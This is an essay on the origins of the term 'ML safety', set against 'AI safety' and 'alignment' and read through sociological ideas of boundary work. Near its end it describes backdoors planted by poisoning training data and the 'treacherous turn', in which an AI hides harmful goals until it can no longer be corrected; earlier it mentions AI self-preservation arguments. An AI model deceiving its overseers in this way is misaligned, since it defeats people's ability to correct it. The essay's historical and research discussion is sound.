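# Why "ML safety"? The name, its makers' reasons and the search for academic acceptance

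## The names in use before 2021 and the arrival of "ML safety"

"ML safety" is a label for research on preventing harm from machine-learning systems. Dan Hendrycks, a computer scientist then at the University of California, Berkeley, and three co-authors used it in the title of a research roadmap in September 2021. Over the next fifteen months, he and other collaborators also used it for a newsletter, a summer program, a course and a conference workshop. Two names for overlapping work, "AI safety" and "AI alignment", were already in wide use, so the need for a third isn't obvious.

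Machine learning (ML) is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by programmers. Programmers choose a flexible mathematical model, usually a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values called weights, and an optimization procedure changes the weights until the model's outputs fit the examples. AI is the older and wider term, and it also covers systems that run on hand-written logic. This difference in scope later came to matter less. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) dates the change to 2012, when better hardware let researchers train much larger neural networks. Rapid progress on image recognition, Atari games and Go followed. By 2021 most of the AI systems that people worried about were ML systems, so the two abbreviations often referred to the same research.

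An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The argument that AI could pose one goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so might start a cycle of self-improvement that far surpassed human intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave the standard example: a very capable system whose only goal is to make paperclips has reason, without any malice, to turn the Earth into a paperclip factory and to stop anyone who tries to interfere. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued more generally that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources.

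ML researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, the best known being NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and much less in journals. Reviewers, mostly other researchers in the field, recommend accepting or rejecting each paper, and accepted papers count heavily in job applications. The conferences also host workshops, which are smaller meetings on one sub-area, run independently by researchers who select the papers themselves. Hendrycks, posting as Dan H on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained this system to readers outside the field when he advertised his own workshop in 2022.

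### From "friendly AI" to "alignment"

The earliest of these names came from outside the universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described the design features and cognitive architecture he thought would produce a benevolent, or "Friendly", AI. Its main goal would be to become friendlier, and it would revise its idea of friendliness as it learned from experience. A few years later he added "coherent extrapolated volition", the proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, wherever those wishes agree. The institute at first meant to build such a system, but it later turned to the dangers of advanced AI and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

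"Friendly AI" described the character of a mind that nobody knew how to build, and it gave ML researchers little to experiment on. But academics could read about it in the 2009 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which discussed both friendly AI and the intelligence explosion.

The word "safety" was also in use on this side of the field before 2015. Roman Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, and Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, published *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012) in the journal *Topoi*. They thought it was a mistake to assign rights and moral agency to all intelligent machines, and proposed instead "a new science of safety engineering for intelligent artificial agents". They took the vocabulary from engineering but were still concerned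 with a hypothetical machine with general intelligence.

"Alignment" has a more respectable origin. In November 2014 Russell, a Berkeley professor, contributed to an online debate about "the myth of AI", and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom had founded at Oxford, reprinted the core of his argument. Russell considered a system that optimizes over n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. Such a system will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the outcome can be terrible even though the system did exactly what its objective specified. Russell called the difficulty of matching the objective to human values "the value alignment problem", and he said that researchers would have to solve it even for fairly unintelligent systems. He compared it to containment in nuclear fusion research, which fusion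 scientists treat as part of their own job.

Russell made the same connection in an essay for Edge, a website that publishes short pieces by scientists. He recommended work on value alignment both because of possible "species-ending problems" and because domestic robots and self-driving cars will need to share many human values. He also named a technique that AI researchers already studied, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what someone wants by watching what they do. A household robot that watches its owner make coffee learns that the owner values coffee, without coming to want any itself. So a reader with no interest in extinction could still see a research problem. An online commenter on Russell's 2014 argument saw the promotional value of this right away, and suggested that MIRI would get further with companies and academics by presenting its work as goal alignment,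 separate from "the whole 'fate of humanity'-thing".

Two researchers, Shapiro and Shachter, had already used "value alignment" in a 2002 conference paper, but few people cited it, and it's unclear whether Russell had it in mind. At MIRI, Rob Bensinger picked up Russell's wording, and Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015. Paul Christiano, who worked on getting AI systems to follow human intentions, was using it by 2016 but still preferred "AI control" for his own problem, following Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He switched in 2017 after an email discussion in which Bensinger objected to "control". In April 2018 he published a narrow definition, that an AI is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. An aligned system can still misread an instruction or make a bad decision, because this definition covers only its motives.

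Wei Dai, a frequent participant in these discussions, objected to the narrow version. He replied that MIRI had used the word more broadly, and that Christiano's definition treated urgent problems, such as helping people understand their own values, as matters of mere competence rather than "alignment". The word continued to spread despite the disagreement. Rohin Shah started his Alignment Newsletter in April 2018, the Alignment Forum opened in July, and Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* came out in October 2020. Russell himself moved on to other phrases, including "provably beneficial AI".

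By the time Hendrycks and his co-authors were writing, "alignment" was also gaining a second audience. David Krueger, an academic who works on existential risk from AI, recalls in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that most AI researchers had not been thinking about the problem, and that many doubted it was real or thought it silly to say that an AI system has goals. He says the language model GPT-3 changed that. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of text, so it did not follow instructions. A user who wanted the French for "apple" had to type a list of fruits with their translations and let the model continue the pattern. Because the model could translate but did not do so on request, a company could now want "alignment" for purely commercial reasons.

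### "AI safety" and "AI existential safety"

"AI safety" came into general use around 2015. Krueger has described the choice of that name as itself an attempt to win legitimacy for work on existential risk. The best-known early use is in the title of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues about accidents in machine-learning systems. The paper makes the later choice of "ML safety" harder to explain, because its authors were ML researchers writing about ML systems for other ML researchers, and they used "AI". Neither "AI" nor "machine learning" was exclusive to one camp, since MIRI published a research agenda in the same year under the title "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems".

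The breadth of "safety" was useful because the word could cover both a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian and the end of humanity, but it left people who cared mostly about the latter without a term of their own. Critch and Krueger (2020) supplied the term "existential safety" in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They stated that the AI systems of the day were too limited to pose existential risks. In their view, present-day safety problems mattered to existential safety only where the solutions would carry over to much more capable systems, and a technique that failed to carry over could do harm by creating false confidence. They added that some problems outside safety, such as fairness and accountability, might become matters of survival if AI grew powerful enough.

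Critch and Krueger also reported that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. They suggested several causes:

- The subject involves so many present and future stakeholders that a single researcher can hardly pursue it.
- Computer scientists had no habit of writing about the possible harms of their own work.
- Most of the relevant research also bears on smaller problems, and authors explain it by way of those because they are more concrete.
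- The idea first became popular as science fiction, and sensational press coverage put some academics off.

In 2020, technical agendas normally left extinction in the background, whatever name they went under. Critch and Krueger broke with this practice by putting "existential" in their title. Fifteen months later, Hendrycks and his co-authors, two of them from the same university as Critch, chose a title without the word.

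### Engineers who had already joined the two terms

Meanwhile, a separate group of safety engineers and industrial researchers with no existential-risk program had been writing about the safety of machine learning for years. They wanted to know whether anyone could responsibly use a learned model in a factory or a hospital.

Nabney, Paven and colleagues (1997), in *Practical assessment of neural network applications*, reported on a joint project of Aston University and Lloyd's Register, the ship-classification and certification body. They wrote assessment guidelines for neural networks and tried them on two applications. In the early 2000s, *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* set out requirements for a network's behavior that would help justify its use in safety-critical systems. According to its introduction, which cites a review by Britain's Health and Safety Executive,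 neural networks in such systems had only advisory roles because nobody had yet argued convincingly that they were safe. At Siemens, Nusser, Otte and Hauptmann (2008), in *Interpretable Ensembles of Local Models for Safety-Related Applications*, built classifiers out of small models, each covering a small part of the input space, so that a person could inspect and verify every model. Otte's *Safe and Interpretable Machine Learning* (2013) used "safe" and "machine learning" together in its title three years before "Concrete Problems".

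The fullest early statement is *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), by Kush Varshney of IBM. It first defines safety in general as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty for outcomes bad enough to count as harms. Risk is the expected loss, which we can calculate when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty arises when we lack the knowledge to determine those probabilities.

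He then asked how far ordinary machine learning achieves this. The usual aim is to find a function h with a low expected loss, R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)], where X is the input, Y the correct answer and L a measure of the error. Nobody can compute that expectation, so practitioners minimize the average loss over m training examples, (1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ), and rely on the two quantities converging as m grows. Varshney objected that this handles risk but ignores uncertainty. The training examples may come from a different distribution than the cases the system will handle. Some kinds of input may be so rare that the training set contains none of them, in which case the model's answer depends entirely on its built-in assumptions. A deployed system also handles a finite number of cases, so a low expected loss doesn't guarantee good results for the few patients on whom a hospital uses it. Finally, L measures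 prediction error, which may not track injury or loss of life.

From this Varshney drew a division between applications. Medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing have severe costs and high uncertainty, so they need safety engineering. Choosing a news story for a web portal, or a compression level for a video stream, has neither feature, and there minimizing average loss is enough. For the serious applications he translated four strategies from older branches of engineering:

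- Inherently safe design removes a hazard altogether, as when an airship builder does without hydrogen. The ML counterpart is to use models that people can interpret and to drop input features that have no causal link to the outcome.
- Safety reserves are margins of the kind that structural engineers add to a load. If θ stands for whatever is unknown about the conditions of use, one looks for the h that keeps the worst-case value of R(h, θ) − R\*(θ) small, where R\*(θ) is the best achievable risk for someone who knew θ.
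- Safe failure means that a model declines to answer when it cannot do so reliably, and a person takes over the case.
- Procedural safeguards lie outside the model, for instance in interfaces that warn non-specialists and in code and data that outsiders can audit.

Several of these ideas overlap with what Hendrycks and his co-authors later grouped under robustness and monitoring. Varshney also hoped to "set an agenda for further machine learning safety research", a phrase that contains the later program's name with "ML" spelled out. He gave the argument about superhuman AI only part of a sentence, saying that some people think these systems are just tools and others think they will soon surpass human intelligence, but that on any view they may need engineering with safety in mind. A longer treatment, *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, followed in October 2016.

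Many other people were working on related questions by then. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), a systematic review, found 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 on topics such as robustness, uncertainty, verification and safe reinforcement learning. The abbreviation "ML safety" appears in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021), a survey first posted that June, three months before the roadmap, though some of its present wording may come from later revisions. The survey drew on both AI-safety papers and software-safety standards.

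So Hendrycks and his colleagues did not coin the phrase. It is unclear whether they borrowed it from this literature or arrived at it independently, and the phrase is obvious enough that either could be true. They attached it to a program that had a course, prizes and an institution behind it, and that was partly motivated by existential risk.

### The program and the people behind it

Hendrycks was involved throughout. In his biography for a talk titled *ML Safety*, he lists a Berkeley doctorate under Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt. He also lists technical work that ML researchers would know even if they had no interest in safety, including the GELU activation function, which is part of widely used language and vision models, and a standard baseline for detecting inputs unlike the training data. He also held a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. His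 co-authors on the roadmap were Steinhardt, Nicholas Carlini of Google and John Schulman of OpenAI.

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, defined their subject (in the text as revised in 2022) as ML research meant to help people get more good out of the technology as its use spreads, with particular attention to distant risks and to rare, extreme ones. They divided the subject into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. "Alignment", the name of a whole field for Christiano and MIRI, thus became one heading out of four. The label spread as follows:

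- 28 September 2021: the roadmap appears, according to the publication list in CAIS's *AI Safety Research*.
- Autumn 2021: Hendrycks publishes the first ML Safety Newsletter, *ICLR Safety Paper Roundup*.
- 20 October 2021: the roadmap reaches alignment researchers through the Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Concrete ML safety problems and their relevance to x-risk* (2021).
- 2022: Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang found the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco.
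- 20 June 2022: ML Safety Scholars begins, a nine-week paid online program for undergraduates.
- Summer 2022: the Center releases the course *Introduction to ML Safety*, which Hendrycks had spent eight months developing.
- December 2022: the Workshop on Machine Learning Safety takes place at NeurIPS, with a recorded session in NeurIPS's *Panel Discussion* (2022).

*Workshop on Machine Learning Safety* lists Hendrycks, Victoria Krakovna, Song, Steinhardt and Carlini as its five organizers. Thomas Woodside was the contact for the Scholars program, which was funded by the FTX Future Fund. Hendrycks started the newsletter as his own project, and CAIS was writing it by *MLSN #8*.

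The terminology took a while to settle. The first newsletter has a section on "External Safety", the area that the revised roadmap calls "Systemic Safety". The organizers also kept using the older name, "AI safety". They called their institution the Center for AI Safety, and when they announced the course on the Effective Altruism Forum, they described it as an introduction to "empirical ML-based AI safety". They used "ML safety" for a roadmap, a newsletter, a course and a workshop, all intended for current or future ML researchers.

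### Possible reasons for the name

No known document explains why the organizers wrote "ML" where others wrote "AI". Their explanations of other wording choices are evidence, but the reason for this one has to be inferred. Several accounts are plausible, and more than one could be true.

The organizers may have wanted to reassure ML researchers, including those who review conference papers. These researchers call their own field "ML", so a name that contains the term presents safety as a topic inside the field. If this is right, the organizers should pay a good deal of attention to that audience in their own writing, and the wording should suit the way reviewers judge papers.

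They may instead have wanted distance from talk of human extinction, which "AI safety" had come to suggest to many people. This claim is stronger than the one about reassurance, because it requires a stigma in 2021 bad enough to be worth avoiding. It also suggests that the name "ML safety" should have become less useful once leading scientists began to discuss extinction openly.

Or the research may really have been different. Someone who thought that existing AI safety work was too theoretical, or addressed the wrong questions, would have had a good reason to give the alternative its own name. The test is whether the program's problems and methods differed from those of work already called "AI safety" and "alignment".

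Another possible explanation, with considerable support, is that the name simply describes the subject. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that ML systems need their own safety methods because learned weights are inscrutable and do not break down into modules that an engineer can check one at a time. The course left out research areas that had no empirical ML component yet, and the first five weeks of the Scholars program taught ordinary machine learning and deep learning before any safety material. Varshney had already arrived at nearly the same phrase when he had no controversy to avoid. Still, Hendrycks and his co-authors may have had other reasons for choosing the name, even if it was accurate. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was also about machine learning, and its title had already given them a well-known name for the subject, "AI safety".

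## What boundary work is and how a name can do it

If the organizers chose "ML safety" partly to keep their work apart from something else, they were doing what sociologists of science call boundary work. Philosophers have long tried to define what separates science from non-science. Karl Popper, for example, argued that evidence must in principle be able to refute a scientific theory. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, pointed out that people distinguish the two every day without a definition. Schools teach chemistry and leave out alchemy, and journal editors reject some manuscripts as unscientific. He therefore studied how scientists themselves draw this boundary, and what they gain by drawing it where they do.

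Gieryn defined boundary work as the attribution of selected characteristics to science (to its practitioners, methods, knowledge, values or organization) in order to build a social boundary that marks some other activity as "non-science". The word "selected" matters because science has many characteristics, and scientists pick the ones that contrast best with whoever is on the other side. The characteristics they pick are usually real. Gieryn compared this to the use of a foil in literature, where readers understand Sherlock Holmes better by contrast with Watson.

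### Three occasions for boundary work

Gieryn thought boundary work was likely when a profession wants to expand into territory that others claim. His example is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in London when British scientists had few jobs and little money. Tyndall's rivals were the churches, which had authority over how people explained natural events, and engineers, who had built steam engines and telegraphs with little apparent help from scientists. He described science as empirical and useful when he was contrasting it with religion, and encouraged an experiment in which the nation would pray for the patients of one hospital, so that someone could compare death rates before and after. When the contrast was with engineering, he described science as theoretical and worth having for its own sake, like Homer's *Iliad*. Public money for civil research reached an unprecedented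 2 million pounds by 1914. Gieryn suspected that the rhetoric had helped, although that is hard to establish.

Scientists also do boundary work to expel rivals who claim to be scientists too. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, George Combe promoted phrenology, the doctrine that the bumps on a person's skull reveal their character, and until about 1820 much of the public took him for a legitimate scientist. The city's anatomists and their allies objected that he mixed science with religion, made claims too vague to test, and bypassed experts to appeal to popular audiences. When the philosopher William Hamilton's measurements contradicted a phrenological claim about the cerebellum, Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. He failed to get a university chair, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science refused him a section for phrenology.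 The anatomists had less success in keeping out phrenology's ideas, and physiological psychologists later took up some of those proposed by its founder, Franz Joseph Gall.

Finally, scientists do boundary work to defend their autonomy. In 1982 the Reagan administration wanted tighter control over scientific publication because it feared that American research was strengthening the Soviet military. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences responded by distinguishing basic research at universities from technology. It attributed the leaks mainly to equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade, and recommended leaving most scientific communication alone. But when the same panel argued for more research money, it stressed how much technology depends on basic research, which made the distinction much less clear.

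Gieryn did not think Tyndall and the panel were hypocrites. Science is both pure and applied, and both empirical and theoretical, so each description was true but incomplete. Professional interests influenced which description the scientists gave to which audience. Likewise, evidence that the name "ML safety" served the organizers' interests would not be evidence that they were insincere or that their program had nothing new in it. Gieryn also expected to find the same style within science, between disciplines and specialties. "ML safety" belongs there, so the idea can apply to it even if nobody called anyone else a pseudoscientist.

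### Names, euphemisms and boundary objects

Gieryn's examples are mostly speeches, reports and public disputes. A name is much shorter, but people usually meet it before they hear any argument, and they use it to guess who the researchers are and what kind of work they do. The term "artificial intelligence" was itself chosen partly to keep a distance from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a talk about the term as a brand, the historian Thomas Haigh quotes John McCarthy, who helped to invent it in the 1950s. McCarthy wrote that one reason was to "escape association with 'cybernetics'", since under the older name he would have had to accept its leading figure, Norbert Wiener, as a guru or argue with him. This is unusually good evidence because McCarthy was explaining his own choice, although he did so years later.

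Boundary work is easy to confuse with euphemism. A euphemism gives the same content a more acceptable name, and it works only as long as the audience doesn't look closely. If a reviewer who dislikes papers about human extinction accepts one under a milder title, but would have rejected it on learning what it was about, the title was a euphemism. Someone doing boundary work claims that the research belongs with robustness and statistics and not with speculation about superintelligence, and the reviewer can examine and dispute that claim.

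Ordinary specialization also produces new names. Cardiologists need a word for treating hearts whether or not the rest of medicine has a bad reputation. Such a name marks a difference in content and doesn't have to raise anyone's standing. In practice, specialization and boundary work often occur together, because a group with its own problems and methods can most easily contrast itself favorably with others.

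Unlike boundary work, which separates groups, a boundary object connects them. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied a zoology museum at Berkeley in the early twentieth century. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to know how environments limit the spread of species, and he depended on amateur collectors, trappers, farmers and university administrators who had other concerns. They could work together because they shared objects that Star and Griesemer described as "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" but robust enough to keep a common identity. On maps of California, for example, the amateurs showed trails and campsites while the biologists filled in the same outline with ecological zones, and neither group had to adopt the other's view of what the map was for.

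"ML safety" might have worked in a similar way, if conference reviewers took it to mean reliable classifiers while some of the organizers were thinking about extinction. But Star later complained that people who borrowed the concept paid too much attention to flexible meaning. A boundary object also has to fit the practical arrangements of shared work, with people moving between a loose common version and more exact versions of their own. By that standard, a word that two groups understand differently may just be ambiguous. A benchmark that one researcher uses to study medical software and another uses to study catastrophic failures is a better candidate than a name.

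### Avoiding the words "artificial intelligence"

In the 1980s companies and governments spent heavily on expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. The programs disappointed their buyers, the money went elsewhere, and the slump that followed is now called the AI winter. Haigh argues that an earlier winter, which many histories place in the 1970s, never happened. He notes that membership of the main computing society's AI group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978.

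*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the printed record of a 1984 conference panel, discusses whether expectations had risen too high. Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which the large government projects failed, funding disappeared and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else", though he did not think this was likely. Haigh judges that all of this had happened by 1989.

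The new names worked in different ways, as Haigh explains in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024). Business software companies sold the basic idea of the expert system, automating a process by applying coded rules, as "business logic", which is close to a pure euphemism. Until recently, researchers usually promoted neural networks as "machine learning" or "deep learning", for two reasons according to Haigh. The failures of the 1980s had made "AI" an embarrassing word, and the main AI organizations belonged to people who worked with symbols and logic, so neural-network specialists felt more at home elsewhere. Leading AI researchers had pushed neural networks out of the field before the slump, and by the 1980s AI textbooks no longer discussed them. Many people had also thought of themselves as working on pattern recognition or machine learning since the 1950s. For them, "machine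 learning" both avoided a stigma and described a real difference.

Haigh's evidence is mostly institutional. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999. By the time it recovered in the early 2010s, researchers had spread across about a dozen meetings, and NeurIPS was growing much larger than the main American AI conference. When Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the leading European AI conference in 2011, invited machine-learning specialists to join its program committee, few were interested.

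This is good evidence of a slump and a separation but weaker evidence about motives. The attendance figures would look the same whether researchers were ashamed of the word "AI" or simply found better colleagues at NeurIPS. Historians need testimony to establish motives, and the journalist John Markoff supplied some in 2005, when he reported in the *New York Times* that some computer scientists had avoided the term for fear of looking like "wild-eyed dreamers".

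The stigma eventually lifted, and companies now sell systems built on neural networks as AI. Researchers had once used the term "machine learning" to avoid "AI", but by 2021 "AI" again attracted money and students. The old embarrassment is therefore unlikely to explain the title of the 2021 roadmap. If the organizers were avoiding something, it was probably a meaning that the whole phrase "AI safety" had acquired.

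### Who owned "nanotechnology"

The engineer Eric Drexler popularized the word "nanotechnology" with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He meant a specific future technology, later called molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build things atom by atom and could copy themselves. He predicted enormous wealth and much longer lives, but warned that runaway copying could reduce the Earth to "gray goo". He and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute the same year to spread these ideas and prepare for the risks.

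Granqvist and Laurila (2011), in *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, traced what happened to the word "nanotechnology" over the next two decades. Most scientists who had heard of Drexler's version considered it science fiction. But as early as 1987, Britain's National Physical Laboratory was using the word for any manufacture or measurement at a scale of 0.1 to 100 nanometers (billionths of a meter). This definition by size let chemists and physicists count much of their existing research as nanotechnology, and Drexler's machines became one speculative idea among many. A science lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that funding for biomedicine was growing quickly in the 1990s while funding for physics and chemistry stagnated, and that nanotechnology was a way to get Congress excited about the physical sciences.

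The chemist Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in 1996, became nanotechnology's best-known advocate. He later acknowledged that Drexler had inspired him to enter the field. He borrowed Drexler's language of a coming revolution but rejected the idea of self-copying machines. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, and American public funding for the field rose tenfold by 2005. In December 2003 Drexler and Smalley debated in *Chemical and Engineering News*. Granqvist and Laurila treat the exchange as a sign that scientists had marginalized Drexler's meaning of the term.

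These scientists took a name that already had public appeal and did boundary work on its meaning, much as the Edinburgh anatomists had with "science". Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, analyze the same debate and call the question of whose research counts as nanotechnology highly political, with consequences for funding and legislation. The two sides also genuinely disagreed about physics. An essay in The New Atlantis (2004), which sided with Drexler, argued that nobody had sustained a scientific case against his proposal and that politicians who funded the field thought they were paying for his vision.

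Foresight's own response was closer to euphemism. Peterson complained in its newsletter in 1998 that "sexy terminology gets picked up by wannabes looking for funding", and expected to have to keep adopting new terms. The newsletter then encouraged members to try other words when discussing Foresight's goals with researchers, policymakers and the public, and to report what worked. By 2005 the institute was playing down self-copying machines and describing its mission as the beneficial use of nanotechnology.

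The evidence about motives is better here than for the AI winter, because the participants wrote down their strategy at the time. Granqvist and Laurila read 52 issues of the newsletter, 262 items from the journal *Science*, 12 congressional hearings and 327 press stories, and they interviewed 16 people. These sources let them compare what the same groups told different audiences.

### What would count as evidence

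The two cases suggest four kinds of evidence about "ML safety": what motives the organizers gave, whether they used different words for different audiences, whether the research itself changed, and what happened to the name once people could discuss extinction openly. Each reading of the name predicts a different pattern.

| Reading | Stated motives | Words by audience | Content | Once the stigma lifts |
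|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euphemism | A wish to hide what the work is about | A safe name for outsiders, the old one among insiders | The same as before | People go back to the old name |
| Boundary work | A wish to be grouped with some researchers and apart from others | Emphasis shifts with the audience | Partly different, with the differences stressed | The name loses one of its uses |
| Specialization | New problems or methods | Much the same everywhere | Clearly different | The name stays |
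| Boundary object | A wish for different groups to work together | One name that each group understands in its own way | Shared tools or tasks | The name lasts as long as the cooperation |

Stated motives are the most direct evidence, but they apply only to the choice the speaker was explaining. The organizers were explaining the wording of the roadmap, not the "ML" in its title.

Nearly everyone adjusts their vocabulary to their listeners, and Tyndall did so without deceiving anyone, so it is easy to read too much into differences between audiences. It is more useful to compare how the same people describe the same project, in the same period, to ML researchers and to readers who already worry about extinction. Euphemism becomes more plausible if the description for worried readers includes a purpose that the one for ML researchers leaves out or denies. If both include that purpose and differ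 only in emphasis, boundary work or ordinary tact is the better explanation.

Comparing the program's content with earlier "AI safety" research can rule out specialization more easily than it can rule out boundary work. Even if the two did differ, the organizers could still have had strategic reasons to advertise the difference, as the neural-network researchers probably did.

What later happens to a name is the least reliable of the four. Neural network researchers went back to the name "AI" once it had recovered. Stigma could explain why they had avoided it, but by then the name also brought in money, which was enough reason to use it. People also keep using names out of habit after the original purpose has gone. A decline of "ML safety" would fit the stigma explanation best if it came soon after talk of extinction became respectable, and if the same people kept doing the same research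 under another name.

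## What the organizers said about their choice of words

About three weeks after the roadmap appeared, Hendrycks explained in issue 167 of the Alignment Newsletter why he and his co-authors had worded it as they did. His comment is the most direct evidence of the organizers' motives, since he was explaining his own choices soon after making them. But the newsletter's readers already followed alignment research, and some may have wondered why a paper by people worried about existential risk hardly mentioned it. That gave him a reason to stress how deliberate the wording was.

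### The newsletter note

Hendrycks said that he and his co-authors had written the paper for ML researchers. The roadmap contained many problems, any of which could leave ML systems unsafe if unsolved. He thought the work would take thousands of people, more than the effective altruism (EA) community could supply. EA is a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members regard AI as an existential risk. Hendrycks wanted more than a third of all ML researchers to work on safety and the field to take AI safety at least as seriously as safety at nuclear power plants.

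With that target in mind, Hendrycks explained in the note that he thought research agendas about artificial general intelligence (AGI) alone would "not get enough market share in time". AGI usually means a machine that can match people at most intellectual work. He also expected researchers who had not yet taken on existing risks to be harder to interest in unfamiliar ones. So he planned to win them over with "interesting problems" and by making safety work a source of prestige, rather than with "alignment philosophy arguments".

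He gave no evidence for this prediction about how a research community changes its mind. It doesn't depend on hiding anything, though. Someone who expected ML researchers to listen politely to the whole case for extinction risk could still think that a paper with several dozen project ideas would recruit more of them. Hendrycks also had reasons to want a large community that had little to do with persuasion. More researchers would make safety methods cheaper, so developers would be more likely to use them. Making ML systems behave well would also take a great many small improvements, more than a few "card-carrying x-risk researchers with the purest intentions" could produce. ("X-risk" is the usual abbreviation for existential risk.)

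Hendrycks then criticized his readers. He wrote that the community would not grow if its members ignored near-term concerns or sneered at people whose work helped with both near-term and long-term safety. His example was research on adversaries, people or programs that construct inputs to fool a model. He accused the alignment community of "textbook territorialism" and told it to welcome excellent researchers who did not post on internet forums or subscribe to effective altruism. In Gieryn's terms, alignment researchers had been doing boundary work of their own.

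Dan H made the same complaint in a forum discussion of an adversarial-training project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. He pointed out that researchers at Meta and elsewhere had worked on similar projects earlier, and he asked readers whether they would count that work as alignment research too, even though the Meta researchers were not motivated by existential risk.

The note also discussed methods. Many safety researchers then studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Most ML researchers worked on deep learning with text or images, and had no use for the standard equations and algorithms of reinforcement learning. Hendrycks granted that an existential catastrophe would probably require an agent good at making long sequences of decisions. But he thought researchers could often study the relevant problems better outside the simple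 simulated worlds that reinforcement learning relied on. He wrote about deep learning both because it suited his audience and because he thought it often allowed better experiments, but he didn't say how much each reason had mattered.

Only after all this did he come to vocabulary:

- The authors avoided phrases such as "AGI" so as not to alienate readers. Research exclusively about AGI was "a nonstarter" for most academics and many people in industry.
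- They wanted to prevent "needless dismissiveness" about existential risks, so they left these implicit, hinted at them, or wrote "permanent catastrophe".

These two remarks are the clearest statement of motive in any of the organizers' writing. Hendrycks said that he and his co-authors had left out certain words because he expected those words to put readers off. He did not mention conference reviewers or the "ML" in the title. In the same note, he used "ML Safety community" without explaining the name.

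### Two problems, explained to two audiences

Hendrycks added that he would have enjoyed discussing at length how one technique in the roadmap, anomaly detection, reduces existential risks. He then explained to newsletter readers how each problem connects to existential risk. He had thus written about the same problems for two sets of readers within a month, so the two accounts can be compared.

Anomaly detection means recognizing inputs or events unlike those a model has encountered before. *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021) previewed the roadmap for academics on Berkeley's AI research blog. In its example, an image classifier labeled a picture with high confidence, though the picture belonged to none of the categories it had learned. A detector could flag such a case for a person to check.

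In the roadmap, Hendrycks and colleagues compared future ML systems to nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Their operators need early warning of hazards, but they suffer from "alarm fatigue" and stop responding if too many warnings are false. A useful detector therefore has to catch most hazards and raise few false alarms. Detectors could also catch malicious users, who have an incentive to try new tactics because operators already know the old ones. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested network intrusion, malware and biosafety as applications.

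In the newsletter, Hendrycks called anomaly detection an "indispensable tool" and gave a different list of things to detect. It included engineered microorganisms that could threaten human survival, ML systems that deceive their operators, rogue ML systems, and "Black Balls", Nick Bostrom's term for technologies that by default destroy any civilization that invents them. The roadmap cites "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", the paper in which Bostrom introduced black balls, in a sentence saying that malicious actors might use ML for research on novel weapons. That sentence doesn't mention Bostrom's argument, so a reader would have to look up the reference to find it.

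The other problem is backdoors, which are hidden flaws that an attacker plants in a model during training so that it behaves normally except when a particular trigger is present. The roadmap's example is a facial recognition system that controls the entrance to a building and admits anyone wearing a certain item of jewelry. An attacker can plant a backdoor by uploading a few poisoned images, sentences or pieces of code to public websites, where developers collect training data. Many products are built from a few large models, so one compromised model could spread its backdoor widely. These are ordinary computer security problems, and a reader can worry about them without having any view about superintelligence.

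In the newsletter, Hendrycks connected this area to the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system with harmful goals behaves well while people can still correct it, then acts on those goals once they can't. Good behavior in tests would be weak evidence about such a system, because it would have a reason to pass them. Nobody plants a treacherous turn the way they plant a backdoor, but Hendrycks called backdoors "a potentially useful related problem", since in both cases researchers have to find a possible sharp change in behavior before it happens. With a planted backdoor, they also know the right answer, so they can check whether their methods work.

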